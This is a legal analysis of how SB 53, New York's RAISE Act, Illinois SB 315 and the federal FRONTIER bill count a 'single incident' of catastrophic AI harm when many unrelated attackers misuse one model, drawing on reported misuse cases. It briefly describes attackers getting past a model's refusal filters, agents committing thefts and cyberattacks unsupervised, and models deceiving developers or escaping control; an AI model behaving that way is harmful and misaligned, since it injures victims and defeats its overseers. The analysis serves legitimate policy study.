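# Repeated misuse of one released AI model: one incident or many?

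## What does the law count, and why is the count disputed?

Several recent American laws on advanced artificial intelligence treat harm as catastrophic once it reaches a fixed threshold, usually death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also arise "from a single incident" (the single-incident requirement), but none of these laws defines a single incident. This omission hardly matters for an explosion or a poisoned water supply, but it matters a good deal when many unconnected people misuse the same AI model and each does damage far below the threshold.

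Suppose a company offers a powerful model to the public as an online service. Over the next six months, 400 people use it to steal, none of them aware of the others. Each runs the model as an agent, which plans and carries out a long task by itself, and the agents commit 2,000 thefts averaging $1 million. The victims lose $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the largest theft is $60 million and the most damaging thief takes $180 million in total. Whether this is legally a catastrophe depends on whether the thefts count as 2,000 incidents, 400, one, or some number in between.

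### The definition in SB 53

The wording comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, chaptered text, 2025). Its definitions are in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

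That section defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its model "will materially contribute to" large-scale harm. More than 50 people must die or be seriously injured, or the damaged or lost property must be worth more than $1 billion. The disputed phrase requires this harm to be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The conduct listed is expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and escape from the control of the developer or user.

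A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Some duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The duties that rest on the definition of catastrophic risk fall on these companies and not on the people who misuse their models, so the count determines a company's duties to the public for conduct that is mostly someone else's.

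The statute defines deploying a model as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. This is commonly called release, and it includes both offering the model as a service on the developer's own computers and publishing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. The definition also lists development, storage and use, but release is the activity that gives 400 thieves access to the model.

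The statute does not define "materially contribute" either, but the phrase plainly does not require the developer's conduct to be the only cause of the harm. The list of covered conduct includes a model giving expert help with a chemical weapon, and such help leads to injuries only if a person makes and uses the weapon. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, calls the standard broad and notes that New York dropped earlier language requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. So a criminal's involvement between the release and the loss does not by itself take the loss outside the definition. The number of incidents remains open, since a developer may have contributed materially to one large incident or to 2,000 small ones.

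An incident meets the casualty threshold only if it has more than 50 victims. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count toward the same total, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and financial damage are counted separately, so an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million of damage meets neither threshold. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property. If one of the 2,000 thefts cut the victim company's stock price by a tenth, only what the thief took or damaged would count.

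In SB 53, the phrase "arising from a single incident" is better read as applying to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. Because it comes directly after "property", with no comma, a reader could apply it only to the billion dollars in damage and count deaths and injuries across any number of events. But the list of covered conduct is attached to the word "incident". If deaths and injuries didn't have to arise from an incident, they wouldn't have to involve the listed conduct either, and any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would qualify, whatever the model had done. A federal bill with nearly the same definition has a comma before "arising", and its sponsors' summary applies the condition to both kinds of harm.

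The definition also describes a risk rather than an event, so the question of how to count comes up at two different times. Before release, a developer assessing its model has to decide whether a wave of small thefts is the sort of harm it must assess. After harm has occurred, the same definition affects whether the developer must report it, because developers must report "critical safety incidents", and one kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

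### The missing definition

The definition of "critical safety incident" does not explain what counts as one incident. For harm of the kind at issue here, it relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which itself refers to a single incident. The same problem arises when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, because the deception qualifies only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The remaining kinds, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, require only that someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so they do not depend on the catastrophic risk threshold, and they offer no rule for counting.

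*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference in Seoul, compares the definitions in regulations and public databases. It finds that the European Union's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's law all define narrower categories of harmful incident but leave the general term undefined. Two of the open problems it lists apply to the 400 thieves. One is "when the same failure recurs, should repeat occurrences count as one incident or many?" The other is how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people or many separate deployments.

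Definitions from outside these statutes support different counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to one of several harms, which could cover a run of connected thefts. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, begins its definition with "a sudden known or unknown event", which is a poor fit for losses that accumulate over six months. Both definitions come from the survey by Sidhu and colleagues, and neither is part of California law.

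Those definitions also didn't depend much on where one incident ends. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough for a "serious incident", so a regulator can establish that a company has something to report without deciding whether ten deaths were one incident or ten. The count matters more under SB 53 because, with a $1 billion threshold, whether any catastrophic harm has occurred can depend on how the harm is divided into incidents.

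An official body could supply the missing rule more easily in New York than in California. The office that will administer New York's law has a general power to adopt regulations implementing it, which seems to cover a regulation on what counts as one incident. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update certain definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists "frontier model" and "frontier developer" first, and Gluck gives "large frontier developer" as the remaining entry. Because "incident" is not on the list, its meaning in California will probably come from the attorney general's choice of cases and from the courts, unless the legislature acts.

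### Which laws carry the requirement

California's wording has spread with very little change. The threshold and the single-incident requirement now appear in three state laws and one federal bill.

| Instrument | Place of the definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | General Business Law, section 1420 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
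| Illinois, SB 315 | Section 5 of the act | Mostly takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Section 2 of the bill | In House committee as of September 2026 |

The New York law considered here is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced the act's original definition of large-scale harm with California's.

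Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same single-incident wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

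The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill, covers slightly different conduct. It adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is not publicly available, but it keeps the threshold and the single-incident requirement. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter, was still pressing in late August for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, as of September 17, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the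 summer had reached the House floor.

Although the bill is at an early stage, it matters to the counting problem because it would displace much of the state legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of a clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in this area. The undefined federal term "incident" would then apply in place of the term in those three laws. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The single-incident requirement would therefore limit this emergency power as well as paperwork duties.

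None of the four texts defines "incident" on its own, though all of them define other terms. California's list of definitions has 12 entries, New York's has 16 and the federal bill's has 22. These lists include "affiliate", "model weight" and "property".

### Two examples to count with

An attacker is a person or group that misuses the model. Attackers are unrelated if they neither coordinate nor know of one another, as is true of all 400 behind these thefts. Aggregation means adding the harms from several events before comparing the total with the threshold. The dispute is about how much aggregation the words "single incident" allow.

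The company trained the model to refuse criminal requests and added filters to catch those it failed to refuse. Suppose 250 of the attackers got past these safeguards by exploiting the same weakness, such as the filters' failure to recognize a theft disguised as a security test. These 250 committed 1,250 of the thefts and took $1.25 billion. The other 150 attackers got past the safeguards in various other ways, committed 750 thefts and took $750 million.

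| What counts as one incident | Largest incident | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Each theft | $60 million | No |
| Everything one attacker does | $180 million | No |
| All thefts through the same weakness | $1.25 billion | Yes |
| All thefts that the release made possible | $2 billion | Yes |

The same victims lose the same money in every row, but the answer changes between the second row and the third. The two lower counts are far below the threshold, which requires more than $1 billion. The largest theft would have to be almost 17 times as large to pass it, and the most damaging attacker would have to take more than five times as much. Counting by weakness gives a total above the threshold, but much closer to it. The attackers who used the weakness took an average of $5 million each. If 50 fewer had used it, each taking that average, the total would be exactly $1 billion, which would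 not pass.

In the second example, the harm is to people rather than property. Twenty unrelated people each get expert help from the model in making a chemical weapon. Each uses the weapon once and seriously injures four people, so 80 are injured in all. The threshold is more than 50 victims. Counting by attacker gives twenty incidents with four victims each, so none meets the threshold. Counting by release gives one incident with 80 victims, which does. Under counting by weakness, the threshold is met only if at least 13 of the attackers exploited the same flaw in the model's safeguards, because 13 attackers account for 52 victims and 12 account for 48.

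The examples also differ in what the model does. In the first, it carries out the thefts itself, while the attackers supply the goal and collect the money. In the second, it gives advice, and people make and use the weapons. The definition covers both kinds of conduct, but under different conditions.

### Three readings of "single incident"

Under the release reading, all the misuse that one release decision makes possible is one incident. The 2,000 thefts count as one incident because a single company decision made the model available to the thieves, so the amount to compare with the threshold is the total, $2 billion.

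Unlike the release reading, the per-attacker reading counts each unrelated attacker's conduct as at least one separate incident. An attacker who robs a bank in March and a hospital in August may well have caused two. Splitting an attacker's thefts this way makes no difference in the example, because even the most damaging attacker's total takings are below the threshold.

The shared-cause reading lies between them. On this reading, misuse that results from the same specific failure, such as one weakness in a model's safeguards, is one incident, however many attackers exploit it. Use of the same model is not enough. The 1,250 thefts through the disguised security test therefore count as one incident, but the 750 others are not part of it merely because the same company released the model.

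In many cases, the three readings give the same result. If one attacker steals $1.2 billion in a single operation, all three put the loss above the threshold. If all the thefts together come to $900 million, none does. The readings differ only when the combined harm is above the threshold but no attacker's share is. The choice of reading also doesn't affect what the thieves are guilty of. A prosecutor could charge 2,000 separate thefts while a regulator treated the whole six months as one incident under SB 53.

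## Which kinds of repeated misuse could qualify?

The three readings differ on which harms to add together, but under all of them a harm counts only if it comes from an incident in which a frontier model did one of the things on SB 53's list. This requirement excludes much of the misuse that AI companies have reported so far.

SB 53's list has three alternative parts, which lawyers call limbs: the weapons limb, the autonomy limb (attacks and crimes that a model carries out more or less alone) and the control limb.

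### Help with weapons

A model meets the weapons criterion if it gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a human is in charge throughout. The injuries in the earlier chemical example therefore count if the model's help was expert-level.

SB 53 has no test for "expert-level", and a lot of ordinary scientific help is borderline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical, because the company's filters had limited the researcher to weaker models that could not do expert-level biology. If that is right, this part of the law would not have applied even if the research had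 produced a weapon.

Another of the report's five biology cases looks more like the problem of unrelated attackers, because a reseller was passing requests to Claude from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on how poxviruses disable immune defenses. That is probably expert-level help, but the help was with a research proposal, and the same knowledge can also be used to weaken a virus. Anthropic describes no release or injury in any of the five cases and does not allege that the scientists meant harm. The cases therefore involve no known harm, while the threshold is more than 50 victims.

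The weapons limb does not cover conventional weapons. Anthropic also found a group of engineers in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Even if they had fielded one and killed 51 people with it, the limb would not have covered Claude's help.

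### Crimes a model commits alone

The autonomy limb requires the model itself to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and to carry out either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, in which the thief lies to get the victim to hand over property, so many frauds fit. Arson, kidnapping and harassment are not on the list. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack".

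The condition about humans matters more than the choice of crimes. The word "no" applies to oversight, intervention and supervision alike, so conduct with a meaningful amount of any of them falls outside the limb. An attacker who picks each target, reads what the agent finds and approves the next step is plainly intervening, so harm from that attack does not count, however many such attackers there are. If 200 of the 400 thieves in the earlier example had worked this way and taken the average $5 million each, half the losses would be excluded. The remaining losses would total exactly $1 billion, which does not exceed the threshold even under the release reading.

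A regulator could answer that "human oversight" in the condition means responsible oversight, which a thief who watches an agent steal does not provide. This reading would avoid the odd result that a developer has less to worry about the more closely criminals manage its model. But the condition refers only to "human oversight", and a thief's oversight fits that description. The odd result also has a fairly natural explanation, since criminals have long used software and the legislature may have wanted to cover only cases in which the software carries out most of the crime.

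It is harder to tell how much direction counts as "meaningful". The thieves in the example only supply the goal and collect the money, which is probably too little, but most real attackers have done more.

### Escape from control

The control limb applies to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It should not be read to cover every case in which an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, even though the model then does something its developer trained it to refuse. Most serious misuse involves getting past some safeguard, so that reading would make the other two limbs largely redundant, along with their careful limits on the kind of weapon, the kind of crime and the role of humans.

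The grammar also counts against it, because the model itself has to do the evading. A model that a thief has tricked into stealing is still doing what its user wants. The limb fits a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems or carries on after its user tells it to stop. The same model could do this to many users in turn, but there would be no attackers, so the per-attacker reading could not be used to count the incidents.

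### What the definition leaves out

Some harm does not count even when a limb seems to apply. The text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack excludes the risk from information a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. If each of the twenty chemical attackers could have found the model's advice in nearly the same form in a public manual, none of the 80 injuries would count.

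This exclusion is narrower than it looks. A developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also covers information rather than actions, so it does little for a developer whose model has carried out a theft. The difficult case is a model that combines scattered public facts into a plan tailored to one attacker's equipment. A court would probably keep such help within the definition, since nothing like the plan may be public even if each fact is.

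Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Since the main definition already requires a material contribution, this may seem to add nothing. It is a useful reminder, though, because attackers rarely use one model and nothing else. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models at different stages. If a thief writes a deceptive email with one company's model and breaks into the network with another's, each developer can argue that its own model made little difference. A total of $2 billion could shrink considerably as developers contest it theft by theft. (The last exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, has no bearing on criminals.)

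Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 may also fall short of the computing requirement for a frontier model. They took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). SB 53 also counts later rounds of training, but these may not bring the models up to the threshold, since *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a clarification that Kaplan's statement already includes them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, guessed that several of the Opus models are below the threshold and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models are above it.

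Apart from one case of copying Claude's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Some of it, perhaps most, may not have involved a frontier model in the legal sense. The federal FRONTIER bill would not solve this, because the U.S. House text lets the official in charge raise the computing requirement by regulation but not lower it.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

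As of early December 2026, no publicly recorded wave of misuse is known to have met both the conduct test and the threshold. The recorded sums are far below $1 billion, and the role of humans in the best-documented attacks also counts against their qualifying.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in ransom notes, and occasionally demanded more. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. Repair costs would add to this, but they would have to be enormous for the total to reach the threshold.

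The conduct was certainly a cyberattack and extortion, and Claude made some of the decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, described the humans in that earlier operation as "very much still in the loop, directing the operations", so the autonomy limb probably would not apply. Because there was only one attacker, the release reading and the per-attacker reading would give much the same total.

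The espionage campaign is closer to the borderline. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organizations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence it worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. But the operator spent those minutes deciding whether the attack should go ahead, and humans also approved the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

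Anthropic's wording could support either side in court. The company called the campaign a cyberattack largely executed "without human intervention at scale", but described the group's method under the heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". Human approval seems meaningful if the attack cannot proceed without it, even if the human gives it quickly, so the limb probably does not apply here either. The harm is also hard to value in money. Stolen trade secrets might count as intangible property, but the owner still has its copy and Anthropic did not estimate the loss. No one is known to have died or been injured.

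Both campaigns took place before SB 53 took effect. By 2026 attackers were leaving more of the work to the model, as they did in five of the cyber campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Attackers | Known reach | Work done with little or no human input |
|---|---|---|
| Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | About 200 client organizations through one breach, thousands through another | Extracting login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours |
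| One Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations targeted | Renewing stolen access and copying victims' cloud files |
| One Chinese-speaking espionage team | About 50 organizations targeted | Searching for software flaws and collecting public documents |
| One Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days, after earlier attacks on travel and finance firms | Testing and attacking live web applications |
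| One French-speaking political hacker | 42 organizations tracked, at least 14 of them entered | Reconnaissance, break-ins and theft for hours or days at a time |

The Russian-speaking extortionist is the clearest candidate for meeting the statute's autonomy requirement. Anthropic reports that this attacker's agents worked "without human supervision", which is close to the statute's wording. But the largest sum in the case is the $1.5 million to $2.5 million the attacker sought for one victim's data. More than 400 victims would each have to lose $2.5 million for the total to pass $1 billion.

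The ShinyHunters breaches reached far more victims, and the losses are harder to estimate. At one airline, the attackers got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic reports no loss from these breaches close to the threshold, though stolen records can do damage for years. It is also hard to say whether the affiliates count as one attacker or several. They used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation, so even someone who counts each unrelated attacker separately might treat them as one.

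Anthropic cautions that humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human directed every step. So the autonomy criterion may well cover a minor attack by an unattended agent but not a much worse one that a skilled criminal ran by hand.

Anthropic found no connection between the five campaigns, so they are a small real example of unrelated attackers misusing one developer's models. They do not all belong to one release, because the attackers used various models over many months. Anthropic also analyzed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If every account belonged to a different attacker, they would have to cause an average of about $1.2 million each in covered damage for the total to pass the threshold.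 A successful intrusion could plausibly cause that much, but many attempts fail, and nothing suggests that the average came close to that amount.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. The reseller in the poxvirus case served more than a dozen customers through one account. The Chinese company Alibaba, by contrast, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in a single campaign to copy Claude's abilities.

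### Fraud and sexualized images

A dating scam from April 2026 comes closer to the autonomy limb than most of the hacking does. A single attacker, a China-based studio, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, with Claude playing over 4,700 characters. In two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting past a quota. Taking money this way could be theft by false pretense, and the characters ran on their own, although the studio hired real people for video calls. Losses of $1 billion seem unlikely, because those 25,000 people would have to spend an average of $40,000 each on in-app coins.

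More conventional scams fail the conduct test. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages in better English. One ran "pig butchering" scams, in which the scammer befriends a victim before proposing a fake investment. Several groups were involved, which could in principle raise the question of how to add their takings, but no total would count under SB 53 because people ran the scams and the model wrote text for them.

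In December 2025 and January 2026, large numbers of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. This wave of misuse had the most output and is the least like anything on the list. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, report a peak of about 6,700 images an hour and a total in the millions. At the peak rate, a million images would take a little over six days. It is unclear how many people made the images or how many appear in them.

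Gomez and colleagues use this case to criticize SB 53 for having no provision on aggregation. It does lack one, but adding one would not bring in the Grok images, because no limb covers them. Making a sexualized image is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The users asked for the images, so the model was not acting unsupervised or escaping anyone's control.

The harm is also of the wrong kind. It is mainly distress and loss of dignity, and no known death or property loss brings it near the threshold. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so a victim might argue that severe psychological harm qualifies, and 51 such victims would meet the numerical requirement. The claim would still fail the conduct test. To cover a wave like this one, the legislature would have to change the list of conduct, since a more generous way of counting would not help.

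### Cyber weapons in the federal bill

The FRONTIER bill would change the result for much of the hacking, because the weapons part of its definition also covers a "cyber weapon" if the model's help is not publicly available. The autonomy part is nearly the same as California's. The federal definition could therefore cover an attack in which a criminal directs every step using malicious software that the model wrote, which California's would not.

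An attack that Google reported in May 2026 fits the new wording well. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group used AI to write a program that let an attacker bypass the two-factor login of a popular system administration tool. The program was a zero-day exploit, meaning that it used a flaw the tool's makers did not yet know about, so help in finding and using that flaw was very unlikely to have been public already.

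The group planned to attack many targets at once. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered. There are no known victims or losses. Google does not believe the group used its Gemini model, according to the Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. A regulator would have to identify the model before it could hold any developer responsible.

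Under SB 53 this conduct would probably not qualify, because the model helped to make a tool and humans planned to use it. Much of the activity behind the 832 banned accounts would probably not qualify for the same reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

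How many of these the federal bill would reach depends on two undefined expressions. "Cyber weapon" could mean any malicious program or only an unusually destructive one. "Publicly available", read literally, covers any help from a chatbot that the public can use, so the limb would miss most released models. That is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, because the bill's exclusion for public information, like California's, doesn't treat information available only from other foundation models as public. If the expression means help that people could get without such a model, routine malware would mostly stay outside the limb and new exploits would fall within it. Many unrelated hackers could then each use the same model to build exploits, run their attacks by hand, and cause losses that count toward $1 billion if the attacks are one incident.

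## What do the changes of wording between bills show?

Earlier bills, including a draft of SB 53 itself, used broader expressions such as "series" and "course of conduct", which are no longer in any of these laws. Whether those hackers' attacks could be one incident depends partly on this change, because courts interpreting an unclear statute sometimes look at its drafts, on the theory that lawmakers who removed words meant to exclude what those words covered. On that theory, the drafting history counts against the release reading, though the legislature left little explanation of why the wording changed.

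### SB 1047 and its "series of cyberattacks"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which generally meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Both houses passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

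The bill's treatment of cyberattacks changed as it went through the legislature. In the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the $500 million in damage could come from attacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". It is unclear whether this phrase was new. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March version, does not mention incidents in this part of the definition, but it condenses the whole definition and may have left the phrase out.

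In June an Assembly committee proposed a slightly different phrase, "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", and applied it to mass casualties as well as damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) discusses many of the amendments one by one, including the new definition of a developer and the rules on shutting a model down, but not this phrase. The closest it comes to explaining the change is a general remark that various language changes clarify the bill's scope and requirements.

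The version that the California Legislature passed has neither phrase. It covers damage from a model conducting, or giving precise instructions for, "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The Legislature's comparison of versions, *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), shows the same words in the August 22 text, so the wording changed between the June hearing and that date.

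"Series" may not have been broader than "multiple related incidents". Attacks can follow one another and have nothing else in common, but people usually call events a series because something connects them. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarized the August text as requiring "$500 million in damages from related incidents", although that text no longer used the word "related". If that reading is right, unrelated attackers would have been a hard case even under SB 1047's provision on cyberattacks. Attackers who all exploited one weakness would more plausibly have counted as related.

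Even without that provision, SB 1047 would have covered the 2,000 thefts. A separate part of its definition covered at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. This part doesn't mention incidents. It refers to "conduct", which can describe one act or thousands, so the natural reading is that all the damage from the model's conduct counts together. The thefts come to $2 billion, four times the threshold.

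This makes the contrast with SB 53 sharper than comparing "series" with "single" suggests. For crimes that a model commits more or less alone, California went from a bill that didn't limit aggregation to a law that strictly limits it.

SB 1047 left less room to add up harms from weapons. It covered the creation or use of a chemical weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", which does not naturally describe twenty weapons that each injure four people. A prosecutor could have tried the bill's residual category, for other grave harms of comparable severity, but 80 injuries in twenty places might not have been enough. So the vetoed bill did not add up every kind of harm, and anyone who cites it in favor of aggregation has to explain why the weapons provision differs.

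The late text of SB 1047 also separated the developer's responsibility from the number of incidents. Harm was outside the definition unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to that text, judges would often have asked whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. A court could apply this test to each theft, exclude any that the thief would have committed against the same company anyway, and add up the harm from the rest.

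The bill's list of reportable incidents fits the release reading less well, because it included the "inadvertent release" of a model's weights but not a release that the developer intended. It also included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This last item is fairly close to the shared-cause reading, since a failed safeguard could be one incident however many people exploited it. However, the list was about reporting, and SB 53 has a different one.

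### New York's clause on intervening criminals

The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed on June 12, 2025, also limited critical harm by cause. According to Gluck's earlier comparison of the two states' bills, the act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage, if a large developer brought the harm about or materially enabled it by creating, using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The comparison shows no requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

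The act instead had a clause on harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a thief who uses the model. This harm counted against the developer only under three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- Someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

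The thefts probably meet the substantial-factor condition, because the company's model carried them out. Whether the company could have prevented a theft depends on the attacker. It could perhaps have fixed the weakness that 250 attackers exploited, but some of the other 150 may have used tricks that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. Even without those 150, the thefts would total $1.25 billion, which is above the threshold.

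Foreseeability is harder, partly because it again depends on how the misuse is counted. When a company offers a capable agent to the public, it is very likely that somebody will steal with it, but not that any particular user will. A court might therefore find the thefts a probable consequence of the release if it considered the thieves as a group, but might find that no single theft was if it considered each thief separately. Even without a definition of "incident", lawyers would still have argued about which way to describe the crime.

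The chemical attacks injure 80 people, so they would not have met the original act's threshold of 100 even if every injury counted.

New York's 2026 amendments removed this clause, which set a limit based on cause, and adopted California's definition. That definition includes the single-incident requirement, which limits which thefts count together. A supporter of the release reading can fairly point out that the legislature removed a protection for developers whose models criminals misuse. But removing it affects whether a given theft can be attributed to the developer, not which thefts count together.

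New York's change is only weak evidence about the meaning of "single incident", because Gluck describes the amendments as bringing the act closer to SB 53. Lawmakers who adopt another state's definition to make two laws match may not have considered each phrase in it.

### The words that SB 53 lost

The most relevant change was within SB 53 itself. In the version of July 8, 2025, harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". Both the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* give this wording. By September 5, only "a single incident" remained.

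| Text | Damage required | Words on adding up harm | Would $2 billion of thefts by 400 unrelated attackers count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | At least $500 million | "single incident or multiple related incidents" for cyberattacks; none for a model's other crimes | Probably |
| SB 1047, as passed | At least $500 million | "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks"; none for a model's other crimes | Probably |
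| RAISE Act, as passed | At least $1 billion | None, but a clause on intervening human actors | Depends on that clause |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than $1 billion | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Probably not |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than $1 billion | "single incident" | Disputed, but less likely than in July |

This deletion makes it hard to believe that "single incident" covers as much as the longer phrase did. Wiener wrote both California bills, and two of the groups sponsoring SB 53, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The people behind the law knew how to refer to a series of attacks or a course of conduct, and their bill did so for part of the summer of 2025. The text that the legislature passed refers only to a single incident.

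But even the longer phrase may not have covered the 400 thieves. A scheme is normally somebody's plan, and a course of conduct is normally a pattern in what one person or group does, so 400 unrelated thieves would have 400 separate schemes. On this reading, the largest total under the July text would have been the $180 million that the most damaging thief took, which is far below the threshold. If the broader wording did not cover unrelated attackers, the narrower wording very probably doesn't either.

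A supporter of the release reading could answer that the relevant course of conduct was the developer's, because the company kept offering the same model to the public for six months. This is possible, since the July text did not specify whose conduct counted, but the argument gives the release reading little support because the legislature removed the words it relies on.

The deletion matters more for a repeat attacker. Suppose one gang uses a model to rob 12 banks over a year and takes $100 million from each. Under the July text, the robberies would almost certainly have counted as one scheme worth $1.2 billion. Under the enacted text, the developer can argue that these were 12 incidents, each far below the threshold. A drafter choosing between the two phrases would probably have had this kind of case in mind, and it involves no unrelated attackers.

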